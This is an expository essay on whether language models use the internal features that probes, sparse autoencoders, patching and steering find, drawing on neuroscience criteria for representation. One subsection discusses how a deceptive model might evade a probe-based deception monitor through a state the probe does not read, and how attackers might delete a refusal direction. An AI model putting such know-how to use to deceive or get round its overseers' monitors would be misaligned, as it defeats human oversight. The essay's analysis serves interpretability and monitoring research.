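# Does a language model use the features found in it? Downstream use as a test of representation

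## Features in language models and the ways of changing them

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. To compute these probabilities, it produces thousands of intermediate vectors, which are long, unlabelled lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from these internal computations. They can recover many properties of the text from the vectors, such as the sentiment of a passage or the grammatical number of a subject. They call such a property, together with whatever carries it inside the model, a feature. Finding a feature does not show whether the model uses it. Neuroscientists face the same problem. They can often work out what an animal is seeing from recordings of its neurons, but many want evidence that the rest of the brain relies on that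 activity before they call it a representation.

A competent language model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are", although the noun nearest to the verb is singular. Suppose a researcher records the vector that the model computes at "keys" and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from it whether the subject is plural. The probe is right almost every time. The model may use that state when it writes "are", or it may take the subject's number from another state, in which case the one the probe reads is a by-product that affects nothing. The probe would be equally accurate in both cases. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced this kind of agreement through Pythia-70m, an open model with only about 70 million parameters. Even there, they found more features that mark plural nouns than features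 that change the verb when altered.

### How the plural gets from "keys" to "are"

The model first cuts the text into tokens, the words and word pieces of a fixed vocabulary. Pythia-70m has 50,304 of them. A common word is usually a single token, and the tokenizer isn't designed to split off grammatical endings, so the model has to learn that "keys" is plural as a fact about that token. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Pythia-70m has six layers, and Pythia-1b, a larger model in the same family, has sixteen. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. It has 512 numbers in the smaller model and 2,048 in the larger.

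Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives; each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a running sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the activation at one position after layer $\ell$ is

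$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$ added at that position. This sum is the residual stream. Every later layer takes the whole of it as input, which is all that "reading" means when researchers say that a layer reads from the stream.

Whatever layer 3 adds at "keys" therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Any later layer can respond to it, though possibly none does. The additive form also makes experiments easy, because a researcher can add or subtract a vector at one point and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Such a change can affect later layers, later positions and the output, which are all downstream of the altered state.

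The model predicts the verb from the activation at the last token, "cabinet", so information about the subject's number has to get there from "keys". According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), a model must at least store the number at the subject, carry it to the position where the prediction happens, and favour the matching verb form there. In the fully trained pythia-1b, a single attention head in layer 13 carries most of this information.

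At the end the model multiplies the last activation by a matrix that yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. For agreement only two of the scores matter, and the usual measure is the difference between them:

$$\text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is}) = \log \frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})}$$

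The two sides are equal because the total cancels. On sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", Yao and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.48 in favour of the correct verb in pythia-1b, so the correct form is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference over other measures, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. Pythia-1b seems to have some of these, since a few of its neurons near the output shift the prediction towards the wrong verb form.

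### Neurons, directions and dictionary units

Researchers use "feature" to mean several things, and grammatical number provides an example of each. The oldest candidate is the single neuron, one of the numbers inside an MLP. Yao and colleagues picked out ten neurons in pythia-1b that are strongly active at plural subjects. These neurons are about as active at singular subjects as at words that are not nouns, so they can fairly be called plural detectors. Few neurons respond to just one kind of thing. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite one in an image classifier that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. Neurons like this, called polysemantic, are poor units of explanation.

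A direction is a vector $v$ in the space of activations, and the product $v \cdot h$ measures how strongly the feature is present in activation $h$. A single neuron is the special case in which $v$ lies along one axis. The output of the layer-13 head in pythia-1b has 256 dimensions for each token, but Yao and colleagues found that editing it along a single direction affected the verb about as much as editing the whole output.

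They could find that direction because they knew which property to look for. Nobody has a list of the properties involved in most of what a model computes, and there may be more properties than dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more features than that, which is the superposition hypothesis, the directions must overlap, and measuring along one also picks up part of the others.

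The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for this situation. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Solinsky and Pakhomov used dictionaries of up to 32,768 units for activations of 512 numbers. An SAE first encodes the activation and then decodes it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

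Here $z_i$ is the strength of unit $i$, $d_i$ is the vector that the unit contributes, the two $b$ terms are constants, and $\sigma$ is a function that helps keep most strengths at zero. Training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as it can. To keep the sum short, it either penalises the total strength of the units or allows only a fixed number, often a few dozen, to be active at once. Researchers do not specify in advance what the units stand for, but work it out after training, usually from the texts on which a unit is most active. Among the units that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70m, one appears to mark plural nouns for people, such as "children". The model uses another to produce plural verbs, but only when other words stand between subject and verb.

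*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) stresses that a unit has a reading side and a writing side. The encoder weights determine when the unit becomes active, and $d_i$ determines what it adds to the residual stream. The two need not have the same meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, units in early layers tend to correspond to particular input tokens, and units in late layers to particular output tokens. A description based only on the texts that activate a unit gives little information about its effect.

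The rewriting is also incomplete. The dictionary misses an error term $e = h - \hat{h}$, so the real activation is the sum of the active units, a constant and $e$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the published sizes of this term. Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so up to 35% was missing. For Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, a curve fitted to dictionaries of increasing width levels off with about 19% still missing, though that figure is an extrapolation. A linear formula can predict part of the error from the activation, and deleting the error from a model of a circuit can badly disrupt the circuit, so it is not just noise. An experiment on SAE units therefore leaves a part of the activation that no unit describes, and the model may be using that part.

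Different training runs also give different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. With about 131,000 units on one layer of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their units. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose the activations but should not be taken as the list of features the model "truly" uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) soften this conclusion somewhat in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They find that the units that recur across runs carry most of the signal that matters for the model's predictions. The other units have little effect individually and seem to be different ways of dividing the same few dimensions.

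Readable descriptions are weak evidence as well. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with some weights frozen at their random starting values, or held close to them, scored 0.87 on an automatic test of how well a description predicts a unit's activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

Some of the disagreement about features is only about the word. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means the carrier inside the model and sometimes the property of the input that it carries. A more consequential disagreement is whether a feature must have an effect. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure that is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept, which excludes anything without an effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count any subspace of the activations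 as a feature and leave its meaning to further evidence. A definition that includes an effect settles half of the question about "keys" and "are" before any experiment. It seems better to let "feature" cover both the property and its supposed carrier, and to establish use by experiment.

### Four procedures and their counterparts in neuroscience

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's activations. The probe does not change the model. Neuroscientists do the same when they train a decoder on recordings from many neurons to tell which stimulus an animal saw.

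Ablation removes a feature or component by replacing its value with an uninformative one. The replacement may be zero, the average over many inputs or the value from another input, and the choice affects the result. For a direction $v$ of length one, ablation to zero means replacing $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)v$; for an SAE unit, it means subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the residual stream. The counterpart in neuroscience is a lesion, or temporary inactivation by drugs, cooling or light.

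Activation patching copies an activation, or part of one, from a run on one input into a run on another. A researcher might run the model on "The key near the cabinet" and save the activation at "key". They would then run it on "The keys near the cabinet", replacing the activation at "keys" with the saved one, and measure how far the logit difference between "is" and "are" moves towards "is". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes copying from an intact prompt into a corrupted one, which shows what restores a behaviour, from copying the other way, which shows what breaks it.

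Agreement sentences also allow a control, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes in a set of 32,000 prompts. Each prompt has one partner sentence with a different subject and another in which only the distracting noun changes ("cabinets" for "cabinet"). Changing the distracting noun should not change the verb's form. No standard procedure in neuroscience copies a state from one input to another in this way. The closest is stimulation that replays, in selected cells, a pattern of activity recorded earlier.

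Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction $v$ to the activations $h$ during a run, giving $h + \alpha v$. The experimenter chooses the strength $\alpha$, which can fall outside the range that ordinary text produces. Steering resembles electrical microstimulation, in which an experimenter stimulates a patch of brain tissue through an electrode and observes what the animal does.

When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed plural SAE units from the activations at plural subjects, the model produced singular verbs, and when they added plural units at singular subjects, it produced plural verbs. Editing the corresponding singular units worked less well. They infer that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default, which fits the plural detectors in pythia-1b. The experiment shows what the model does after an edit, so a further argument is needed to conclude that the model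 uses these units when it chooses a verb without one.

### Monitors and edits

This question matters more when the feature is deception. A developer can train a probe to detect deceptive reasoning and use it to monitor a deployed model, with an alarm that goes off when the reading gets too high. Barez and colleagues note that such a detection may be a false alarm, and that it takes a targeted intervention to find out. A low reading is some evidence that the model is not deceiving anyone if its deceptive behaviour depends on the state that the probe reads. But if that state is a by-product, the model could deceive by another route while the reading stayed low. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe is highly accurate but steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

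Developers may want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and attackers may want to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Either can look for a corresponding direction and delete it. But if the model never used that direction, deleting it won't change the behaviour, even though the probe will no longer find the feature. A direction that does affect the behaviour may not be the only one. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but other, unidentified structures may also produce refusals.

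## What neuroscience requires before it says that a representation is used

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence that neuroscientists offer for a representation into four kinds: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Researchers can estimate the first three from recordings alone. Functionality means that the brain uses the recorded state in later processing. This is a causal claim, and no formula like those for the other three measures it.

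### Ripe apples

Pohl and colleagues explain their terms with an imaginary experiment. An experimenter shows apples to a person, records brain activity and notes which apples the person eats. The ripeness of the apple is $s$, the neural response is $r$, the decision to eat is $b$, and any other property that might matter, such as colour, is $n$. The hypothesis is that $r$ represents $s$. For a language model given "The keys near the cabinet", $s$ would be the subject's grammatical number, $r$ the activation at "keys" and $b$ the verb.

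The formulas come from information theory. The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(x) = -\sum_i p(x_i)\log_2 p(x_i)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy $H(x\mid y)$ is the uncertainty about $x$ that remains, on average, for someone who has learned $y$. The drop from one to the other is the mutual information, $I(x;y) = H(x) - H(x\mid y)$, which is the same in both directions. With these quantities,

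$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}$$

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes. Neuroscientists usually estimate it by training a decoder, as interpretability researchers do with a probe. The result is only a lower bound, because a better decoder might extract more. Specificity is the share of the response's own variability that ripeness accounts for, and it is low if noise, arousal or other properties of the apple also drive the response. Invariance is 1 if colour makes no further difference to the response among equally ripe apples, and lower if it does. All three measures run from 0 to 1. They are harder to apply to continuous variables such as activations, which have no obvious total amount of variability to divide by.

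The scores also depend on which properties the experimenter varies. Suppose the experimenter buys a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones do not. A brain area that responds only to colour will then appear sensitive to ripeness. The experimenter can correct this by finding a variety that can be ripe while still green, and by using a conditional measure, $I(s;r\mid n)/H(s\mid n)$, which measures information about ripeness among apples of one colour. Similarly, a unit that responds to a final "s" would look like a plural detector on a list of regular nouns. Testing it on "bus", which is singular, and "children", which is plural but has no final "s", would reveal the mistake.

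High sensitivity is a poor guide to where in the brain a representation is. Information about the stimulus cannot grow along a causal chain, so early stages are at least as sensitive as later ones. Later visual areas gain specificity to complex properties, such as an object's category, and invariance to things like its orientation. Information about the prompt also cannot grow across the layers of a language model, so no layer contains more of it than the starting vectors of all the prompt's tokens taken together.

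### What 90% agreement is worth

Let $s$ be a fair binary feature (half the apples are ripe), and let $r$ be a binary response that matches it 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. Then $H(s)$ is one bit. For someone who has seen the response, the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(s\mid r) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

The mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bits and sensitivity is about 0.53, so a response that is right nine times out of ten removes only about half of the uncertainty. The response also takes each of its two values half the time, so $H(r)$ is one bit and specificity is also about 0.53.

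Adding a second bit to the response, independent of ripeness and equally likely to be 0 or 1, doubles the entropy of the response to two bits but leaves the information about ripeness unchanged. Sensitivity remains 0.53 and specificity falls to about 0.27. If the added bit is pure noise, the response is still perfectly invariant to colour. If the bit records colour instead, $H(r\mid s)$ is about 1.47 bits, one of which is due to colour, and invariance to colour drops to about 0.32. Specificity is the same in both cases, so only the invariance score distinguishes noise from a second feature. An activation in a language model resembles the case with colour. It carries the word's identity and much else besides its number, so the whole vector has low specificity to any one property, which is a good reason to look for a direction within it.

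Finally, suppose that another tissue contains an exact copy of the original one-bit response, and that nothing reads the copy. The copy has the same entropy as the response that the person acts on, carries the same information, and scores the same 0.53 on both sensitivity and specificity. But destroying the copy would not change which apples the person eats.

### Spill-over and self-monitoring

Functionality separates the response from its copy. Pohl and colleagues expect later processes that rely on information about $s$ to get that information from $r$, the representation of $s$. In the example, the person eats an apple because $r$ indicates that it is ripe. The functional criterion requires a state to meet this condition before it counts as a representation. Something downstream must depend on the state, and what it gets from the state must be information about the represented feature.

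Their diagram of the experiment contains two states that are related to ripeness but do not meet the condition. One is in an area into which activity from $r$ spills over. Its activity varies with ripeness and with what the person eats, because $r$ varies with ripeness and the person acts on $r$, but the area has no role in processing ripeness. The other state is in areas that monitor the person's own behaviour and register the decision to eat. If people mostly eat the ripe apples, this activity indicates ripeness too, but it follows the decision and cannot have contributed to it.

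Language models have a close counterpart to self-monitoring. After a model writes "are", the word becomes part of its input, and the activation at "are" indicates that the subject was plural. That activation may affect later words, but it did not influence the choice of "are".

Pohl and colleagues also accept effects on other neurons as evidence of use, even if nothing shows up in behaviour at once. They cite an experiment in which stimulating the frontal eye field, a region that helps to direct gaze, increased the information about a stimulus in visual area V4. In their view, the strongest evidence comes from intervening directly on $r$ while leaving the stimulus and the task unchanged. Their main example is a series of experiments on monkeys that watched moving dots.

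### Moving dots and area MT

The middle temporal area, or MT, is a region of the visual cortex where more than 90% of neurons are selective for the direction of motion. Each neuron fires most for one direction, its preferred direction, and neighbouring neurons share a preference, forming small columns. An electrode stimulates whatever cells lie near its tip, so in MT it can stimulate a group of cells that share a preferred direction. In most of the cortex, the cells near the tip might respond to quite different things.

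*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes three kinds of experiment that use the same task. The monkey keeps its eyes on a central point while a cloud of dots appears to one side for a second or two. Some percentage of the dots move together in one direction and the rest flicker at random. Two lights then come on, and the monkey reports the direction by looking at one of them, and gets a drink if it is right. The experimenters make the task harder by lowering the percentage of dots that move together. The monkey's threshold is the percentage at which it answers correctly on 82% of trials.

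They first tested whether MT neurons carry good enough information. For each of 60 neurons, they calculated how well an observer could judge the direction of motion using only that neuron's responses and those of an imaginary partner with the opposite preference. In 76% of cases, the neuron's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. In the example they plot, the threshold was 4.4% of the dots moving together for the neuron and 6.1% for the monkey. Pohl and colleagues would call this evidence of sensitivity, and it shows that MT could support the judgement.

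The lesion experiments came closer to showing use. The experimenters injected a toxin that destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT on one side of the brain. The next day, thresholds for motion in the opposite half of the visual field were three to eight times as high as before. Thresholds in the other half had not changed, nor had the monkey's ability to judge the orientation of a faint stationary grating. The impairment was therefore specific to motion, though the monkey recovered within a week. Newsome and colleagues saw a further gap in this evidence, because destroying MT would also disrupt the judgement if MT only supplied a steady, unspecific drive to another area that contains the real direction signals.

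Salzman, Britten and Newsome closed this gap with an experiment published in 1990. They lowered an electrode into MT until they found a site where the cells' preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres. They showed dots moving either in that direction or in the opposite one, in the part of the visual field to which those cells responded. On half of the trials, in random order, they sent weak pulses of 10 microamperes through the electrode for as long as the dots were visible. Earlier work suggested that this current directly excites cells within about 85 micrometres of the tip.

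If the monkey's judgement depends on these cells, stimulating them should make it report their preferred direction more often. Stimulation had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it shifted the monkeys' judgements towards the preferred direction. Salzman and colleagues found that stimulation had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction in one session, and an extra 20.1% in another. These are large effects for an animal whose threshold can be as low as 6%.

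Several details make it hard to explain the result as a general disturbance. In one penetration, the preferred direction reversed abruptly as the electrode advanced. Stimulating on either side of the reversal, at sites only 250 micrometres apart, pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions, which a general disturbance could not do. When the experimenters moved the dots to a part of the visual field that the stimulated cells did not cover, the effect shrank greatly or vanished. The eye movements the monkey had to make varied from session to session and had no fixed relation to the preferred direction, so the current was probably not just triggering a movement.

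The 32 sites without a significant effect are weak evidence against use. The experimenters could map the columns only along the line of the electrode. They concede that in some sessions the current almost certainly reached columns with other preferences, which could have weakened its effect.

Later work by Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) also measured response times, letting the monkey answer whenever it was ready. Stimulation sped up decisions for the preferred direction and slowed decisions for the opposite one. Response times changed even on trials where the monkey did not choose the preferred direction. This fits a process in which evidence for each option accumulates until it reaches a threshold, with MT supplying some of the evidence. These results support a more detailed claim about use than a shift in choices alone would, because they begin to describe what the consumer, the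 process that reads MT's activity, does with that activity.

Newsome and colleagues concluded only that judgements in this task depend partly on MT neurons. They had chosen a stimulus that suits MT and gives as little information as possible to mechanisms that ignore direction, and they had tuned it to each group of cells. Their results therefore do not show that most motion perception depends on MT.

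### Predicting choices from recordings

Experimenters cannot always stimulate or silence the cells that interest them, so they have looked for signs of use in recordings. A correlation between $r$ and $b$ is not enough, because both depend on the stimulus. Experimenters therefore usually hold the stimulus constant. If a decision depends on $r$, random fluctuations in $r$ should affect it, and $r$ should predict the decision under these conditions.

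Pohl and colleagues describe several successes in predicting an animal's report from its neural activity. A flat projection of dots on a rotating transparent cylinder appears to turn one way, then the other, although the image favours neither direction. Activity in area MT predicts which direction the animal reports. In the primary visual cortex, single neurons predict above chance which orientation a monkey will report on trials where the image contains no oriented signal. The stimulus feature cannot be a common cause of the activity and the report in these cases, since it never varies.

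This improves on decoding the stimulus, but it does not rule out either of the unused states in the apple experiment. An area that receives spill-over from $r$ also picks up the random fluctuations of $r$, so it will predict the choice. A self-monitoring area will predict the choice better than any sensory area can, because it registers the choice itself. Pohl and colleagues cite an example from a study of human decisions, in which motor activity that reflected the choice fed back into early visual areas, so activity there could predict a choice partly because the choice had already begun to form elsewhere.

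Intersection information is a more refined measure, which counts only the information that $s$, $r$ and $b$ have in common. The information $r$ carries about $s$ may be unrelated to the information it carries about $b$. For example, a person might eat whenever hungry, whether or not the apple is ripe, and have a response with two independent parts, one that tracks ripeness and one that tracks hunger. The response carries information about ripeness and also predicts eating, so an experimenter who checked the two relations separately might conclude that it guides the choice of ripe apples. The intersection information in this case is zero. The measure therefore tests something close to the second part of the functional criterion, that the information that reaches the behaviour concerns the right feature.

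A measure computed from the joint distribution of $s$, $r$ and $b$ still cannot establish that $r$ has a causal role in the choice. A copy of $r$ that nothing reads would agree with $r$ on every trial, so any such measure would have the same value for both. A state that simply records the finished choice scores even higher, since it contains everything that the choice reveals about the stimulus.

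Pohl and colleagues describe the general problem as one of missing data, since an unobserved response may always explain the relation between the observed one and the behaviour. A researcher studying a language model can avoid this problem by recording every activation. But if two activations match across all the sentences in a dataset, the researcher can't tell from correlations which of them the verb depends on, and has to change one while leaving the other alone.

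### Where the requirement comes from

The idea that information must be used before it counts as a representation is older than the methods for testing it. Pohl and colleagues trace it as far back as a 1968 report on neural coding by Perkel and Bullock. The best-known modern source is a 2000 review, *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, in which deCharms and Zador define a neural code as "a system of rules and mechanisms by which a signal carries information". By itself, that definition requires only that the signal carry information. But Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, also credit the review with a two-part notion of representation, in which a state must relate to the thing it represents and the animal must use that state, so that it helps to determine behaviour.

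By then the MT experiments had shown how to test the second part experimentally. *Sense and the Single Neuron*, a 1998 review by Parker and Newsome, is the usual reference for two tests of whether neural activity underlies a perception. Manipulating the activity, as in microstimulation of MT, should alter what the animal reports perceiving, and preventing the activity, as in the MT lesions, should impair its perception.

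The same group was careful not to take selectivity as proof of use in other cases. Some neurons respond to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that gives a sense of depth. By 1998, neuroscientists had known of such cells for three decades and had found them in many visual areas, including MT. DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome warned in *Cortical area MT and the perception of stereoscopic depth* (1998) that the existence of these cells does not guarantee that they contribute to depth perception, because some may play other roles.

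In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), the philosophers Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein apply this requirement to brain imaging. Researchers can recover a great deal about what a person was looking at by using decoders that combine the signals from many points in a scan. The paper argues that this success is a poor guide to what the decoded region represents, because the brain may not use what the decoder finds. The inference it criticizes, from decoding to representation, is the closest in neuroscience to a claim about a language model that rests on a probe.

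Baker, Lansdell and Kording require more than use. They say a representation must correspond to its object, have a causal effect on behaviour, and have that causal role exclusively, so that its absence blocks the behaviour. It must also have a purpose, which determines when it is in error. The exclusivity requirement seems too strong, because an animal may use one of two routes and fall back on the other when the first is gone. Under this requirement, the monkey's recovery after a small lesion would count against MT as a representation of motion even before the lesion, when stimulation could change the monkey's decision. The functional criterion, as Pohl and colleagues frame it, concerns only where the downstream process normally gets its information.

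### Does representation require use?

Not everyone accepts the functional criterion. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three notions of representation and decline to rank them.

At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. A person's heart rate represents their excitement, and a hidden layer of a neural network represents its input. Much of machine learning uses this notion, which suits questions about how much information a state preserves and how that information is arranged. But Level 1 has trouble accounting for error. Someone who puts on prism glasses at first reaches to the wrong side of an object. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents the object's location, but their visual states carry as much information about it as anyone else's, so Level 1 gives no reason to call them wrong.

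Level 2 adds that the information must be usable, meaning that it is relevant to something the system does and is in a form that a plausible downstream reader could extract. The retina's output contains the identity of every object in view, but only in a form that takes a lot of further processing to extract. Linear probes test for Level 2 because a probe that can only take a weighted sum shows whether a single downstream neuron or layer could pick up the feature in one step. A positive result supports an account of how the system might work but leaves open whether it does work that way.

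At Level 3, a state must have a causal role downstream. The fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, meets this standard because stimulating it makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Baker, Lange and colleagues apply the same standard to language models. They write that a state that correlates with a concept gets a model to Level 2, but Level 3 requires that intervening on the state predictably affects the output.

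Level 3 also has problems. A person may memorise a sentence in a foreign language by its sound, long before they understand it. The stored pattern doesn't help them understand the sentence now, but it may once they have learned the language. A strict demand for use would exclude the pattern until then. Even when a state is used, its causal role doesn't settle what it represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a part of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at them, but they still disagree on whether it represents food or small moving objects. An effect on behaviour is also not enough to make something a representation, since a stroke can change how a frog catches prey without carrying any information about prey.

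Whether a representation is used also depends on which user is meant. Baker, Lange and colleagues take the user to be whatever process receives the state as input and performs the task at hand. This may be a brain area, the whole animal or someone outside it. For example, an engineer can drive a robotic arm from recorded brain activity whether or not that activity moves any muscle. By the same reasoning, a developer's deception monitor uses the state that its probe reads, even if the model does not.

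At a 2024 conference, Baker, Lange and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which of the three levels matched how they think about representation, and which matched what they publish. The answers varied widely. Several people thought at a higher level than they published at, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was informal, but it suggests that some researchers have use in mind when they write about decoding.

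Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences*, put the question to 736 researchers in a more controlled way. In one of their studies, all participants read about a brain area whose activity correlated perfectly with a stimulus. Some also read how the area was connected to a wider network, which was meant to suggest that it had a function there. This had no detectable effect on how far they agreed that the area represents the stimulus. Neuroscientists and psychologists gave answers near "neither agree nor disagree" on that claim, though they readily agreed that the area responds to the stimulus.

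This result counts against Pohl and colleagues' belief that neuroscientists implicitly agree on what is characteristic of representation. It is not decisive, because a place in a network is much weaker evidence of use than the effect of silencing or stimulating an area. Many leading experimenters insist on use, but others use the word "representation" without a settled view, so neuroscience as a whole does not insist on it. Pohl and colleagues treat functionality as one of four kinds of evidence and leave it to philosophers to say what a representation is.

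Some philosophers doubt that the question needs an answer. Rosa Cao, who also co-wrote *Use and usability*, published *Putting Representations to Use* in 2022. According to Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, she argues that whether something is a representation depends partly on the explanatory context and on how scientists use it. This sense of use differs from the one in the MT experiments, where the user is the rest of the monkey's brain.

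Richmond goes further and argues that neuroscience can do without a definition of representation. An ecologist can explain a decline in fish by a decline in trees, although biologists have no good definition of "fish" or "tree". He judges a concept by what it helps scientists do. On his account, scientists who call the fusiform face area a representation of faces are using relations in the world as a model of the brain. They treat the way eyes, nose and outline make up a face as a hypothesis about the steps by which the brain gets from an image to a recognised face. The dispute over whether the area represents faces or some wider category is then about which tasks it contributes to and which model describes it best.

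A researcher who follows Richmond doesn't have to decide whether an unread copy counts as a representation. But Richmond requires these models to describe the brain's causal structure accurately, so the researcher still needs experiments to find out, for example, whether recognising a face depends on the fusiform face area.

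## The argument from downstream effect to use, stated for a language model

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the activation at "keys" from which a probe can read the subject's number. The researcher moves the activation along it until the probe reads "singular", and the model now continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "is". It is tempting to conclude that the model uses this direction to represent the number of the subject. For any state and any feature X, that conclusion needs four premises:

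1. A state represents X for a system only if it carries information about X that the system uses.
2. If changing the state alone changes downstream processing as a change in X would, the system uses that information.
3. The intervention changed that state alone, and changed it to a value that the model could have produced itself.
4. X explains the effect, and not something correlated with X.

Therefore, the model uses the state as a representation of X.

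Premise 1, the functional criterion, makes use necessary for representation but not sufficient. Someone who thinks a representation must also be capable of error will therefore want to add a fifth premise.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A circuit receives two shapes and two faces. One gate outputs 1 if the shapes match, and another outputs 1 if the faces have the same expression. The final gate outputs 1 if the shape gate and the face gate agree. When both pairs match, all three gates output 1. Forcing the face gate to 0 then changes the final output to 0, as would changing one face's expression. The circuit therefore uses the information that the face gate carries about the faces.

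They also describe a circuit that gives the same output as the previous one for every input but works differently. It still has a shape gate, but another gate computes the answer directly from all four items, and the output copies that gate. The shape gate is right every time, so a probe would read it perfectly. Forcing it to the wrong value doesn't change the output, because no other part of the circuit uses it.

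Even in this case, the verdict depends on what counts as an intervention. If an experimenter may rewrite what the gates compute as well as set their values, the circuit with the unread gate can imitate every intervention on the other circuit. Geiger and colleagues accept that it then represents, in one sense, whether the shapes match, though no single state carries that content. For a language model, it seems safer to define "changing the state" more narrowly, as setting all or part of an activation to a chosen value, which is what ablation and patching do.

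### What would defeat each premise

Premise 1 fails if a state can represent something without being useful to anyone, as it can at Baker and colleagues' Level 1. It also wouldn't apply to language models if a network that only predicts text had no goals for its states to serve, an objection that needs a longer answer.

Premise 2 fails if an edit can have the right effect through a state that the model does not normally use. This could happen if the edit activates a hidden pathway, a route to the output that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

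Premise 3 may fail because one activation carries many features. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines a test on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Given "The man with the children [blank] at us", the model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher removes the information about grammatical number from an activation, and the preference disappears. But the edit has also scrambled information about the sentence's structure, which the model may have needed to find the subject. An edit can also produce a combination of values that no text would produce, and the model's response to it is then a poor guide to how it processes ordinary text.

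Premise 4 fails if some other property accompanies X in the test sentences and explains the effect. Philosophers call a hard version of this the disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, take from Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state becomes active when an animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state may represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. Both labels fit every recording. Landau and Keren conclude that correlation isn't enough to choose between the labels, and that one has to look at the state's function. An intervention gives some evidence about that function, but choosing between two labels also requires inputs that fit only one of them.

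### From no effect to no use

Researchers also argue in the other direction. They change a state, see no effect, and conclude that the model does not use it. This argument has premises of its own:

- The intervention removed the information about X from the state.
- Nothing downstream changed.
- Nothing else stood in for the missing state.

Therefore, the model does not normally use the state as a representation of X.

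People tend to leave out the premise about stand-ins. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that tests on single components systematically miss redundant causes, and that redundancy is very common in neural networks. Philosophers call it overdetermination when several causes are present at once and each is sufficient, and preemption when one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it if the first had been absent. Self-repair after an ablation can be a case of preemption.

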